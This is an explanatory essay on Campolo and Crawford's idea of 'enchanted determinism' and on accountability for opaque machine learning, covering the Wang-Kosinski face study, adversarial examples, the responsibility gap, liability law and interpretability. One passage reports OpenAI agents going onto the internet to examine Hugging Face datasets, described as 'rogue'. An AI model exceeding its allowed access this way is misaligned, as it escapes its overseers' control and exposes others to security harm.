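# Alexander Campolo on explainability and accountability in opaque machine learning

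## What is "enchanted determinism", and how is it said to weaken accountability?

Alexander Campolo is a historian of data, statistics and machine learning at Durham University in England. In 2020 he and Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, gave the name "enchanted determinism" to the common practice of describing machine learning systems as both astonishingly accurate and impossible to explain. They argued that this protects the people who build the systems, because it makes the systems hard to question and their makers hard to blame. The argument bears on who is accountable when a program labels someone a credit risk or a likely offender and no one can explain why.

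Campolo's CV lists two years as a research assistant at the AI Now Institute, a centre Crawford co-founded at New York University, before he received his doctorate from the university in 2019 with a dissertation on data visualization. He then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Chicago and moved to Durham's geography department in 2021. According to the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's profile, *Alexander Campolo*, he is now an assistant professor (research) and studies the history and social uses of generative models. He gave a talk on "enchanted AI" in Berkeley in 2018, but he and Crawford share equal credit for the published argument.

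### Deep learning and disenchantment

The argument concerns deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Programmers wrote the rules for older systems, but in deep learning they supply examples and a measure of error, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers, until the error is small. Campolo and Crawford (2020) illustrate this with face recognition in *Enchanted Determinism*. Programmers don't define facial features for the network. Its early layers come to respond to correlations between neighbouring pixels, later layers combine those into larger patterns, and the finished network may recognise faces well without any reference to eyes, noses or mouths. The network is opaque in the sense that its designers can read every parameter and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

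To explain what is odd about enchanted determinism, they turn to the sociologist Max Weber, who described the modern world as disenchanted, though his German word, *Entzauberung*, is closer to "de-magification". Weber meant a belief more than a body of knowledge. Most people cannot explain the machines around them, but they assume that some expert can, and that one can "in principle, master all things by calculation".

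Deep learning only partly fits Weber's account. It consists entirely of calculation, and organisations use it to sort and predict, much as Weber would have expected. But even the experts can't explain why it works so well, and they often admit it. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told an interviewer that the technique's success was "still a kind of magic". Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, wrote in 2012 of the "black art" needed to build a working system. Campolo and Crawford also quote researchers who open their papers by praising what neural networks achieve and then concede that theory lags behind.

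Enchanted determinism is a way of talking about deep learning that presents it as magical and outside present scientific knowledge, yet able to detect patterns that give "unprecedented access to people's identities, emotions and social character". The paper uses "determinism" in two senses, neither of them the physicist's. In the first, people talk about a person's sexuality or criminality as a settled fact that a machine can detect. The second concerns how the systems are used. Campolo and Crawford write that systems become deterministic when institutions impose them unilaterally in places like hospitals and courts, so that the classification does much to decide what happens to the person.

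Campolo and Crawford distinguish enchanted determinism from marketing hype. Hype promises more than a product can do, so a failed demonstration discredits it. Enchanted determinism operates "when these systems succeed", at least by the narrow engineering criteria that their creators have picked, so showing that a product does not work leaves it unanswered. Campolo and Crawford differ here from Hubert Dreyfus, an earlier critic they admire, who compared AI to alchemy in 1965. Dreyfus thought that a few early successes were hiding a failed research programme, whereas they worry about systems that meet their targets.

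### The argument step by step

The paper moves between theory, history and cases and never lists its steps. Put in order, they come to six.

1. Researchers or makers show that a system is accurate, by a score on a task of their own choosing and often beside a lower human score.
2. They, or the journalists who write about them, add that nobody can explain how the system does it.
3. Accuracy takes over the job of explanation. If the predictions are good, it seems pedantic to ask what causes what. Campolo and Crawford connect this with the "big data" writers of around 2010, who held that with enough data useful correlations would do.
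4. Human choices drop out of view: where the training data came from, which categories it used, what the company was trying to sell. The output looks like a discovery, free of anybody's judgement.
5. When harm follows, the makers can ask "how could we have known?"
6. The people whom the system has classified lose the grounds for contesting the result. They cannot see what it rests on, and its reputation for accuracy counts against them before they start.

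The argument depends heavily on the fourth step. Although a trained network is opaque, the choices in that step are not. Somebody decided to use a police gang database, which Campolo and Crawford call a notoriously inaccurate source, and that person could say so and defend the decision. Accountability weakens when people treat "we can't explain this output" as if it meant "we can't explain this system". The first claim may be true even when the second is false, and only the second would excuse anyone.

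### Move 37 and the panda

Campolo and Crawford's first case is AlphaGo, the program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They date the match to 2015, but the newspaper reports they cite show that it took place in March 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the experts watching. A reporter for *Wired* called it beautiful and took it as a sign of the "rather mysterious talents of modern artificial intelligence", and Lee said he was speechless. When DeepMind released successors that learned by playing against themselves, its researchers called the performance "superhuman" and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spoke of "chess from another dimension".

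Campolo and Crawford contrast this vocabulary with a plain description of AlphaGo, which had trained on a huge stock of past games and was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale no player could match. They also say that it analysed every possible move, which is an overstatement. Go has far too many continuations for that, and AlphaGo's networks narrowed the search to the promising ones. They conclude that the language of genius places such systems "outside of understanding, outside of regulation, outside of responsibility".

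The quotations support the first two steps. They can hardly support more, because a Go match has fixed rules, an undisputed winner and no injured party, so nobody at DeepMind needed protection from blame. The remark about regulation is an extrapolation from how people spoke about a game to how they might speak about a bail decision.

The second, more important case dates from 2014, when the researchers Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint, specially computed pattern to a photograph that an image classifier had correctly labelled a panda. The picture looked unchanged to people, but the classifier now labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Campolo and Crawford mention the obvious danger that someone might alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

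The trick is easiest to follow in a classifier that simply adds up pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. Change every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upward where its weight w is positive and downward where it is negative. The total then moves by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No single pixel changes visibly, but a photograph has many thousands of them, and small changes that all push the score in the same direction can add up to outweigh the original score. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

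This is good evidence against step 3. A classifier can score very well on its test images and still make serious errors on pictures that differ from them imperceptibly, so the score does not explain what the system is responding to. Goodfellow and his co-authors similarly concluded that labelling the test data correctly does not show that a model understands its task.

Adversarial examples are harder to fit with the rest of the argument. Campolo and Crawford present them as the dark side of an enchanted technology, but the researchers who made the panda picture also offered an explanation of it in ordinary mathematics. After they published, developers of image classifiers could hardly claim that they couldn't have known about that kind of failure. Because experts had said openly what they did not understand, later developers had a known hazard to take into account.

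### Effect or strategy?

Almost all the paper's evidence for the discourse is quotation from researchers, executives and journalists. Quotations can show that people talk this way, but they are thin evidence for steps 5 and 6. The paper puts "how could we have known?" in quotation marks, but Campolo and Crawford attribute the question to nobody, and they document no developer who avoided a lawsuit, a fine or bad press by talking about magic. Some of the people they quote were criticizing their own field. François Chollet of Google spoke of "folklore and magic spells", and his colleague Ali Rahimi of alchemy, to attack sloppy method. An engineer who admits to not understanding a product also gives people reason to ask why the company released it.

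Campolo and Crawford could reply that they are describing an effect, not a motive. They follow Michel Foucault in asking what a pattern of statements does, regardless of who makes the statements or why. On this reading, the talk "has the effect of placing deep learning systems beyond responsibility and liability", even if nobody planned it and Russell did not want to protect anybody. This answers the complaint that they impute bad faith. But they still lack evidence that the effect occurred, such as a regulator who held back or a complainant who gave up.

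Later writers have tended to make a stronger claim than the 2020 paper does. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, say that the critique of enchanted determinism shows how people use claims to magic "strategically to avoid legal or moral responsibility". Colonial powers accused the peoples they conquered of magic and used the accusation to justify repression and dispossession, so Thomasen and Kellen ask why a reputation for magic should help the AI industry. They answer that in both cases talk of magic hides who is doing what to whom.

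Damien Patrick Williams is blunter in *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic…*, arguing that hype lets AI's proponents claim to have built something of great power "over which they have no responsibility or control". Williams also says the builders "hide their true goals" behind the supposed objectivity of data. This allegation of concealment is about what particular people know and intend, so it needs evidence such as internal documents or testimony. The essay is mostly about myth and religion and contains no such evidence.

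Some evidence suggests that companies make AI seem magical on purpose, though the aim appears to be sales. *Imposing AI* (2025) documents how software companies mark AI features with a spark icon and mauve gradients, both borrowed from the imagery of magic. It describes this as a deceptive design pattern that encourages adoption and sidesteps questions about environmental and political effects. The blog Making Science Public (2026) likewise describes the enchantment of generative AI as "not altogether unintentional", citing corporations' choice of images and their executives' language. A company that makes its product seem magical to attract customers may also gain a defence against blame, even if nobody planned it.

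The engineers themselves may use the word "magic" for the simpler reason that they are puzzled. *Toward a phenomenology of mystification* (2026), an ethnography of AI technologists, describes generative models so opaque that running experiments on them is often the only way to study their inner workings.

The nearest thing to an actual case of the shield came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI had developed went onto the internet to examine datasets hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents presented OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks of behaviour, when they should have been treated as a matter of ordinary corporate responsibility. This is recognisably step 5, but it fits step 1 poorly, because enchanted determinism is supposed to operate when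 systems succeed, and here the talk excused a failure. The case also concerns only how the agents were described, and doesn't show whether a company actually faces lighter consequences for a breach because people call its agents rogue.

Other recent work suggests that the excuse is possible but not yet a documented habit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published two months after the Hugging Face incident, still lists companies blaming their AI "agent" as something "we could see". *No One to Blame* (2026) reports interviews with people who work with AI. One of them, a specialist in responsible AI, wondered whether a developer who had set only the initial parameters was still accountable after the model had spent six months learning from new data. The doubt was sincere and did not depend on seeing the model as magical. If such doubts are common, opacity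 and change over time may weaken accountability even without enchanted language.

### If the ability is real

Campolo and Crawford count "superhuman" among the myths. They write that we face complex statistical modelling, fed with extraordinarily detailed data about everyday life, rather than a superhuman intelligence. This contrast was always a little shaky, since a statistical model can be better than any human at a particular task, as AlphaGo was at Go. By the end of 2026, the contrast had become very hard to maintain.

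On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the distribution of the prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern, and many mathematicians thought it the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and running two independently written checkers, with no errors. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, calls it his subject's "Move 37 moment" and thinks people will remember it as the point when they realised that AI had overtaken humans in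 arguably the hardest mental endeavour.

The talk around the proof resembled what the 2020 paper describes. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, wrote that even without the "hows" or "whys", "now we know it's true". The headline credits AI alone. Yet according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Romero also repeated Alpöge's statement that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted the figure was a joke and that the real one is about 60,000. So even with a genuine achievement, the talk understated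 the human contribution and exaggerated how incomprehensible the proof was, as steps 2 and 4 would lead one to expect.

The first step is stronger than before. The success is real, and its makers did not choose the test, since the problem is 167 years old and outsiders ran the checks. The second step holds for now but is weakening quickly. Within five days, a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, which is still incomplete.

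Mathematics and social classification differ at step 3. Nobody has to accept the Riemann hypothesis because Claude is usually right, since a checker can go through the public proof line by line without relying on any information about Claude. Mathematicians are therefore justified in accepting the result even if they do not understand it. No such checker exists for the statement that a crime was gang-related. A system's accuracy at that task is its rate of agreement with labels that somebody supplied, and if the labels are bad, a more capable system will reproduce them more faithfully. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most of the judgements that worried Campolo and Crawford cannot be tested that way, or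 can be only after someone has decided what counts as the right answer.

That decision is one of the choices in step 4, and someone has to make it however capable the system is. Step 6 still holds for a related reason. A person misclassified by an excellent classifier needs to know what the result was based on as much as a person misclassified by a mediocre one, and may find it harder to get a hearing.

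Real superhuman ability makes the excuse in step 5 more believable for any single output, because nobody could have foreseen a move like AlphaGo's move 37. But it weakens the excuse for the decision to deploy, because a company that advertises a system as able to find what no human would find has said in advance that the system will surprise it.

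## Who answers for a decision that no one can explain?

Campolo and Crawford's main example of deep learning applied to people is a study of faces and sexual orientation, in which nearly every human choice is on record. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans…*, which reported that a program could distinguish gay from heterosexual people in photographs better than human judges. They presented the study as a warning about privacy, and no institution used their program on anyone. The case can therefore show how reporting a percentage hides the choices that produced it, but not how a maker escapes blame for harm.

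### What the researchers chose

Wang and Kosinski took their photographs from an American dating website and treated what users declared on their profiles as the correct answer. People pick dating photos to attract a particular kind of partner, so the pictures may carry deliberate signals that a passport photo would not.

A commercial program, Face++, located the faces. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked each person's gender and race, and Kosinski and Wang kept only white faces. Campolo and Crawford call this "data cleaning as racial exclusion". In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang say that they tried to get a more diverse sample and that the result would probably hold for other groups. They also used only two genders and two orientations, and left out bisexual people. About half of the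 35,326 images showed gay people, a far larger share than in the population.

Next they ran the faces through VGG-Face, a deep network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. It turned each face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski compressed these and fed them to a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Almost all the opacity is in the 4,096 numbers, since nobody can say what most of them stand for. The steps before and after are ordinary research design, which the researchers could explain and their critics could dispute.

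With one photograph per person, the classifier scored 81% for men and 71% for women. Human judges, also recruited on Mechanical Turk, scored 61% and 54%. As Campolo and Crawford point out, beating one group of crowd workers is weak evidence about what people can do in general, and even weaker evidence about whether anyone should judge sexuality from a face.

### What 81% means

Campolo and Crawford report that the network could "correctly identify sexuality from a facial image 81% of the time" for men, but the figure is an AUC, or "area under the curve", not the share of men classified correctly. It means that when one gay man and one heterosexual man are picked at random, the classifier gives the gay man the higher score 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The test also guarantees that exactly one of the two men is gay, and nobody has that information when judging a stranger.

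To label individuals rather than rank pairs, someone has to choose a cut-off score above which the program labels a man gay. Suppose the scores in each group form a bell curve, with the same standard deviation in both groups and the centres d standard deviations apart. The chance of ranking a pair correctly is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. Setting this to 0.81 gives d ≈ 1.24. With the cut-off halfway between the two centres, the program labels about 73% of each group correctly, since Φ(d/2) = Φ(0.62) ≈ 0.73.

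If it is applied to 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay, it flags about 51 of the 70 and wrongly flags about 251 of the other 930 (27%). Only about one in six of the roughly 300 men flagged is gay.

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the general formula. If a share p of the population is gay, and the classifier is right about a share α of gay people and β of straight people, then the chance that a flagged person is gay is

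pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β)).

With p at 4% and both accuracies at 90%, the answer is 27%. Straight people so outnumber gay people that even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than correct hits.

Gelman and colleagues add that the study gives no reason to think that most people flagged in the general population would be gay. That is true for a cut-off like the one above, but not for all cut-offs. In their note, Kosinski and Wang consider the same population of 1,000 men, using a classifier that sees five photographs of each man and ranks 91% of pairs correctly. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. A police force could therefore draw up a short list of targets and be right about most of them, while missing most gay men. This assumes that the classifier would do as well on the general public as on dating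 profiles, which nobody has shown.

The cut-off matters for accountability because the user, not the network, has to set it, which Kosinski and Wang call a "non-trivial decision." In setting it, the user decides how many people to accuse wrongly for each one identified correctly, and can do so without knowing what any of the 4,096 numbers mean.

### What the classifier may have picked up

Wang and Kosinski tried to explain their result. They wrote that "faces contain more information about sexual orientation than can be perceived" by people, and suggested a cause, the theory that hormone levels in the womb influence both orientation and the shape of the face. They argued that the classifier's scores fitted the theory because gay men's faces looked slightly more feminine on average and lesbians' faces slightly more masculine. Campolo and Crawford object that being "consistent with" a theory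 had replaced evidence for it, and that articles the study cited in support were much more doubtful. In the note, Kosinski and Wang say the match doesn't prove the theory but does support the validity of their findings. The match would support the findings only if the theory were already secure and other explanations did not predict the same differences.

Other explanations were possible. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell noticed eyeshadow on the straight woman and glasses on the gay man in the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had published. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore much less eyeshadow than straight women, and gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often and liked how they looked in them. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely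 than men attracted to men to have a beard, moustache or goatee, but the difference vanished among men in their forties, which looks more like fashion than a lasting effect of hormones before birth.

They also built a classifier from survey answers. Given pairs of women, one lesbian and one straight, it picked out the lesbian 63% of the time using only the answer about eyeshadow. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, compared with the deep network's 71%. This damages the claim of superhuman perception, but the comparison covers only women, and it shows that grooming could explain the network's score, not that the network used it.

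Their remaining suggestion was camera angle. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, so if straight men tend to hold the phone lower, that habit will look like a difference in bone structure.

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, tested several of these ideas on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. Leuner rebuilt the deep-network classifier and a second one that used only the positions of facial features. Leuner then added a third, which was given each face blurred to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, too coarse to show an eye, nose or jaw.

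| Classifier or judge, one photo per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski's deep network | 81% | 71% |
| Human judges in their study | 61% | 54% |
| Leuner's deep network | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner's facial-feature positions | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner's five-by-five blur | 63% | 72% |

*All figures are the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.*

The blurred squares did as well as the detailed facial measurements. Yet Leuner's other tests partly contradicted the 2018 critics. Balancing the men's photographs for facial hair, and then for glasses, barely changed the deep network's score. Head angle correlated at most weakly with orientation, but this was a mild test because Leuner had already discarded photos taken from steep angles. The outline of the face, which was central to the hormone argument, went from one of the best clues in the original study to one of the worst in Leuner's.

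Most of the gay men's photos in Leuner's dataset came from a site for gay men and most of the lesbians' photos from a site for lesbians, while all the straight people's photos came from a third site. Leuner acknowledges that websites may compress images differently and that a classifier could detect the differences. Some of the classifier's score may therefore reflect which site a photo came from.

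Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, went further by masking photographs until only a thin border of background remained. Classifiers using only those pixels still predicted orientation better than chance, as did classifiers using only three numbers for the average brightness of red, green and blue. Kosinski and Wang cite this study and Leuner's as successful replications. Both studies did replicate the finding that dating photos reveal orientation, but they weaken the claim that the face itself reveals it.

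A more serious doubt, still unresolved, is whether the original study's results can be replicated. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman (2024) published an anonymous correspondent's reanalysis of the study's shared data. After shuffling the data and repeating the published selection procedure, the analysts got scores below 57%, well short of the original 81% and 71%. Gelman hadn't checked their work. The shared files also differ from the originals because Wang and Kosinski removed some variables and added noise to protect anonymity, though they said this should change the results only minimally.

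Nobody has a complete explanation of the 81%, but outsiders learned a good deal about it with a questionnaire and some blurred pictures, without deciphering the network. The word "inexplicable" described how far the investigation had got. Kosinski and Wang reply that the threat to privacy is the same even if the cause is grooming, and they are right for someone living under a government that punishes homosexuality. But the cause matters a great deal to someone trying to contest a label, because it is much easier to dispute a judgment based on the brightness of a photograph than one based on what a face supposedly reveals.

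### Norms made from examples

Campolo returned to these hidden choices in a later article with the philosopher Katia Schwerzmann. *From rules to examples* (Campolo and Schwerzmann, 2023) compares two ways computers exercise authority over people. A programmer's rule is explicit, but nobody has to state a norm that a system derives from examples.

They argue that people have to turn data into examples by collecting, formatting and processing it until a norm can emerge. In a summary, *The ethics of examples in machine learning* (2023), they call this making data "exemplary". They study three ways of doing it. Labelling attaches the answer that the system should learn to give. Feature engineering determines which properties the system considers. Scaling enlarges the data and the models so that they reveal regularities that nobody specified in advance.

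Campolo and Schwerzmann call the result "artificial naturalism". The norm looks natural, as if it had always been in the data, but it depends on a great deal of human preparation. The examples "sit ambiguously between data and norm" because they record how some people are, and the system then uses them as the standard for judging others.

In the face study, the dating profiles supplied the labels, and the features were 4,096 scores that a network had learned from a large collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier's norm for a gay face therefore seemed to come from the faces themselves. If Wang and Kosinski had written a rule saying that men with narrow jaws and bright photographs are gay, readers would have asked them to justify it. A norm learned from examples has no obvious author, but people chose the examples and can answer for that choice.

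### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the strongest case against holding the makers and operators of machine learning systems to account, and it doesn't depend on treating those systems as magical. He argued that we normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can know what it will do and can control it. If a factory machine injures someone because its operator ignored the manual, we blame the operator. If it fails despite correct use, we turn to the manufacturer.

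Learning machines break this arrangement because their designers don't write the rules and can't read them off afterwards. If a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on experiences the designer never saw, and its mistakes are part of how it learns. The operator understands it even less. Matthias concluded that in a growing class of cases, nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

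This argument is harder to dismiss than talk of alien genius. It is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and real ignorance about a system differs from feigned ignorance. But the argument fits some systems much better than others. Wang and Kosinski's classifier stopped learning before they tested it, and they could measure its error rate. They could therefore have estimated in advance how many heterosexual men it would mislabel, though not which ones.

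The computer scientist Joshua Kroll disputed the broader belief behind such arguments in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018). He argued that software is never wholly inscrutable, because people build and operate it for a purpose. Even if its inner workings are obscure, investigators can compare what its designers meant it to do with its inputs, its outputs and its effects on people. Its operators must also have decided that it was fit for use, and we can hold them to account whether or not they had grounds for that decision. Kroll thought that much apparent inscrutability comes from power, as when a company refuses to let outsiders examine its system.

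Kroll's reply is convincing about the decision to deploy, and the re-analyses of the face study support it. But it doesn't entirely remove Matthias's gap. Suppose a bank tests a lending model carefully, monitors it and fixes the faults it finds, but the model still rejects one applicant for a bizarre reason that no reasonable test would have caught. Blaming an engineer for that rejection would be unfair.

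The applicant can still have a claim on the bank, because blame and liability are different. To blame someone is to judge that they acted badly, which usually requires that they could have foreseen the harm. Liability is a legal duty to put things right or pay, and the law often imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. In many legal systems, the keeper of a tiger must compensate anyone it mauls, however good the cage was, and an employer must pay for many of the wrongs that employees commit at work. The reasoning is that those who create a risk and profit from it are usually better placed than the victim to reduce it or insure against it. The weakest part of Matthias's argument is the claim that the loss of foresight undermines liability as well as moral responsibility.

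### How the law treats the excuse

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, was an early test of who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

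Nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave its answer. Moffatt only had to show that the answer was wrong and that he had reasonably relied on it. But the decision has limited reach, because the tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts. Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to prove, since he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and the airline had published the correct one. A man whom a program has labelled a gang member has no published correct answer to compare with the label.

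California has since put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other defences and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In a negligence case, a company can therefore still try to show that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

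The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is stricter because an injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale, the feature that Matthias thought would free manufacturers from responsibility.

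The directive also means that a company may help the claimant by saying that nobody can understand its system. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer may try to rebut that presumption.

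A manufacturer can still usually escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a company's own ignorance is not enough.

The larger limitation is that the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy isn't grounds for a claim by itself. A man exposed as gay by a face classifier, or a woman wrongly refused a loan by a credit model, would generally have to rely on data protection or discrimination law. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in a wider range of claims, including some about discrimination, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

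## Would explaining how models work restore accountability?

When someone is denied a loan or jailed before trial because of a computer's score, product liability law rarely helps, so an explanation may be the first thing they need. Interpretability researchers try to provide one by studying how models produce their outputs. Campolo and Crawford call these researchers' approaches "ingenious", but write that interpretability is not a "simple panacea" that will inevitably displace enchanted determinism. They doubt that whatever is informative to a machine will also inform people, and they worry that explanations may come only after the harm is done. They also note that researchers disagree about what an explanation is, and that someone has to choose who it is for. Some of these doubts have held up much better than others.

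### How researchers look inside an image network

The 2020 paper mentions two methods. One is the saliency mask, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the network's answer. The usual way to make one is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the network's score for a label such as "husky" would change if that pixel changed slightly. This is the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. The mask highlights the pixels with the largest derivatives.

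Such a mask can be very useful. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, mention a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A mask that highlighted the snow would show anyone what had gone wrong.

Feature visualisation starts from the network instead of a particular picture. Researchers pick a unit inside it and adjust an image until the unit responds strongly. Christopher Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explain in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that the resulting images show what a network, or part of one, responds to. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes an earlier experiment of this kind in which dog faces spread across the picture, probably because the network had trained on so many photographs of animals. In that case the method revealed something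 about people's choice of training data.

Campolo and Crawford cite adversarial examples as a reason to doubt that people will understand what such methods find. The connection is closer than they spell out, because in the simple classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, the explanation and the attack come from the same numbers. The derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the weight wᵢ. A saliency mask shows the sizes of these weights, and the adversarial pattern, which looks like noise to a person, follows their signs.

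Masks have other weaknesses. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel in the image may produce a very different mask. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that a mask shows where the important pixels are but not how the network uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018) shows two nearly identical masks for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". For the face classifier, a mask highlighting the chin would not have shown whether beards, bones or camera angles mattered, so the critics needed separate tests.

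Still, even Rudin, who opposes relying on such explanations in high-stakes decisions, thinks they would have exposed a medical network that relied on the word "portable", a label for the type of X-ray machine that was printed on the images. The doubt about human understanding is strongest when a network uses patterns that people have no words for, and much weaker when it uses snow or a printed label.

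### What counts as an explanation, and when it comes

Lipton found that researchers used "interpretable" to mean several things. Sometimes they meant that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, sometimes that each part of the model had an intuitive meaning, and sometimes that they could prove training would reach a single solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a formula with thousands of inputs may have a simple form but be too long for anyone to keep in mind at once.

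Other researchers leave the model opaque and construct a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for an output after the model has produced it. Lipton notes that human decisions are interpretable only in this way, since people can give reasons for a decision without knowing how their brains reached it.

Guidotti and colleagues likewise found "no agreement on what an explanation is". Some of the methods they surveyed produce a set of rules, others a decision tree or a typical example. Some explain the whole model and others a single decision. They also found no serious attempt to measure how well people understood the explanations.

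Disagreement of this kind matters more when the law gives people a right to an explanation than it does in a laboratory, where researchers can pick whichever method suits their question. Berry (2023), in *The Explainability Turn*, quotes a recital in the European Union's data protection regulation that describes a right "to obtain an explanation" of an automated decision and to challenge it. Rudin objects that the regulation leaves unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A company could then choose the explanation that shows it in the best light. Lipton warns that engineers could, deliberately or not, train a system to give plausible but misleading reasons. He compares this to university admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues like "leadership" that disguised racial discrimination.

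Campolo and Crawford's worry that explanations come too late is less convincing. They call explanatory techniques "backwards-looking" because these provide post-hoc reasons, "potentially only after harms have been recognized". But "post hoc" means after the model has produced an output, and an organisation can test a model and explain its outputs long before anyone uses it on the public. If explanations come after the harm, it is usually because the organisation didn't examine the model earlier.

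### One bail decision

Campolo and Crawford think that interpretability "only emerges with deep contextual knowledge" of the social structures, and even the histories, in which people use a model, and is not simply a property of the model or technique. They don't work through an example, but a bail hearing illustrates their point.

Suppose a judge sees a high risk score for a 22-year-old man with two prior offences and refuses him bail. The score comes from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts widely use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. According to Rudin, it uses more than 130 factors, but the seriousness of the current charge isn't one of them. The judge is supposed to weigh that separately, though Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

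The developer needs to know which inputs drive the score and whether any do so by accident, in enough technical detail to fix the fault. Interpretability tools mostly serve this purpose. The developer also needs to know how people fill in the form, which studying the formula would not reveal. If staff enter 130 answers by hand and get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

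A regulator is less interested in this one man than in how often the program wrongly gives high scores to people of different races, and whether a simpler method would do as well. The regulator also has to ask whether the program predicts crimes or arrests. Where police patrol one neighbourhood much more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. Someone could understand every step of the calculation and still miss this, which is the best support for Campolo and Crawford's claim about social context.

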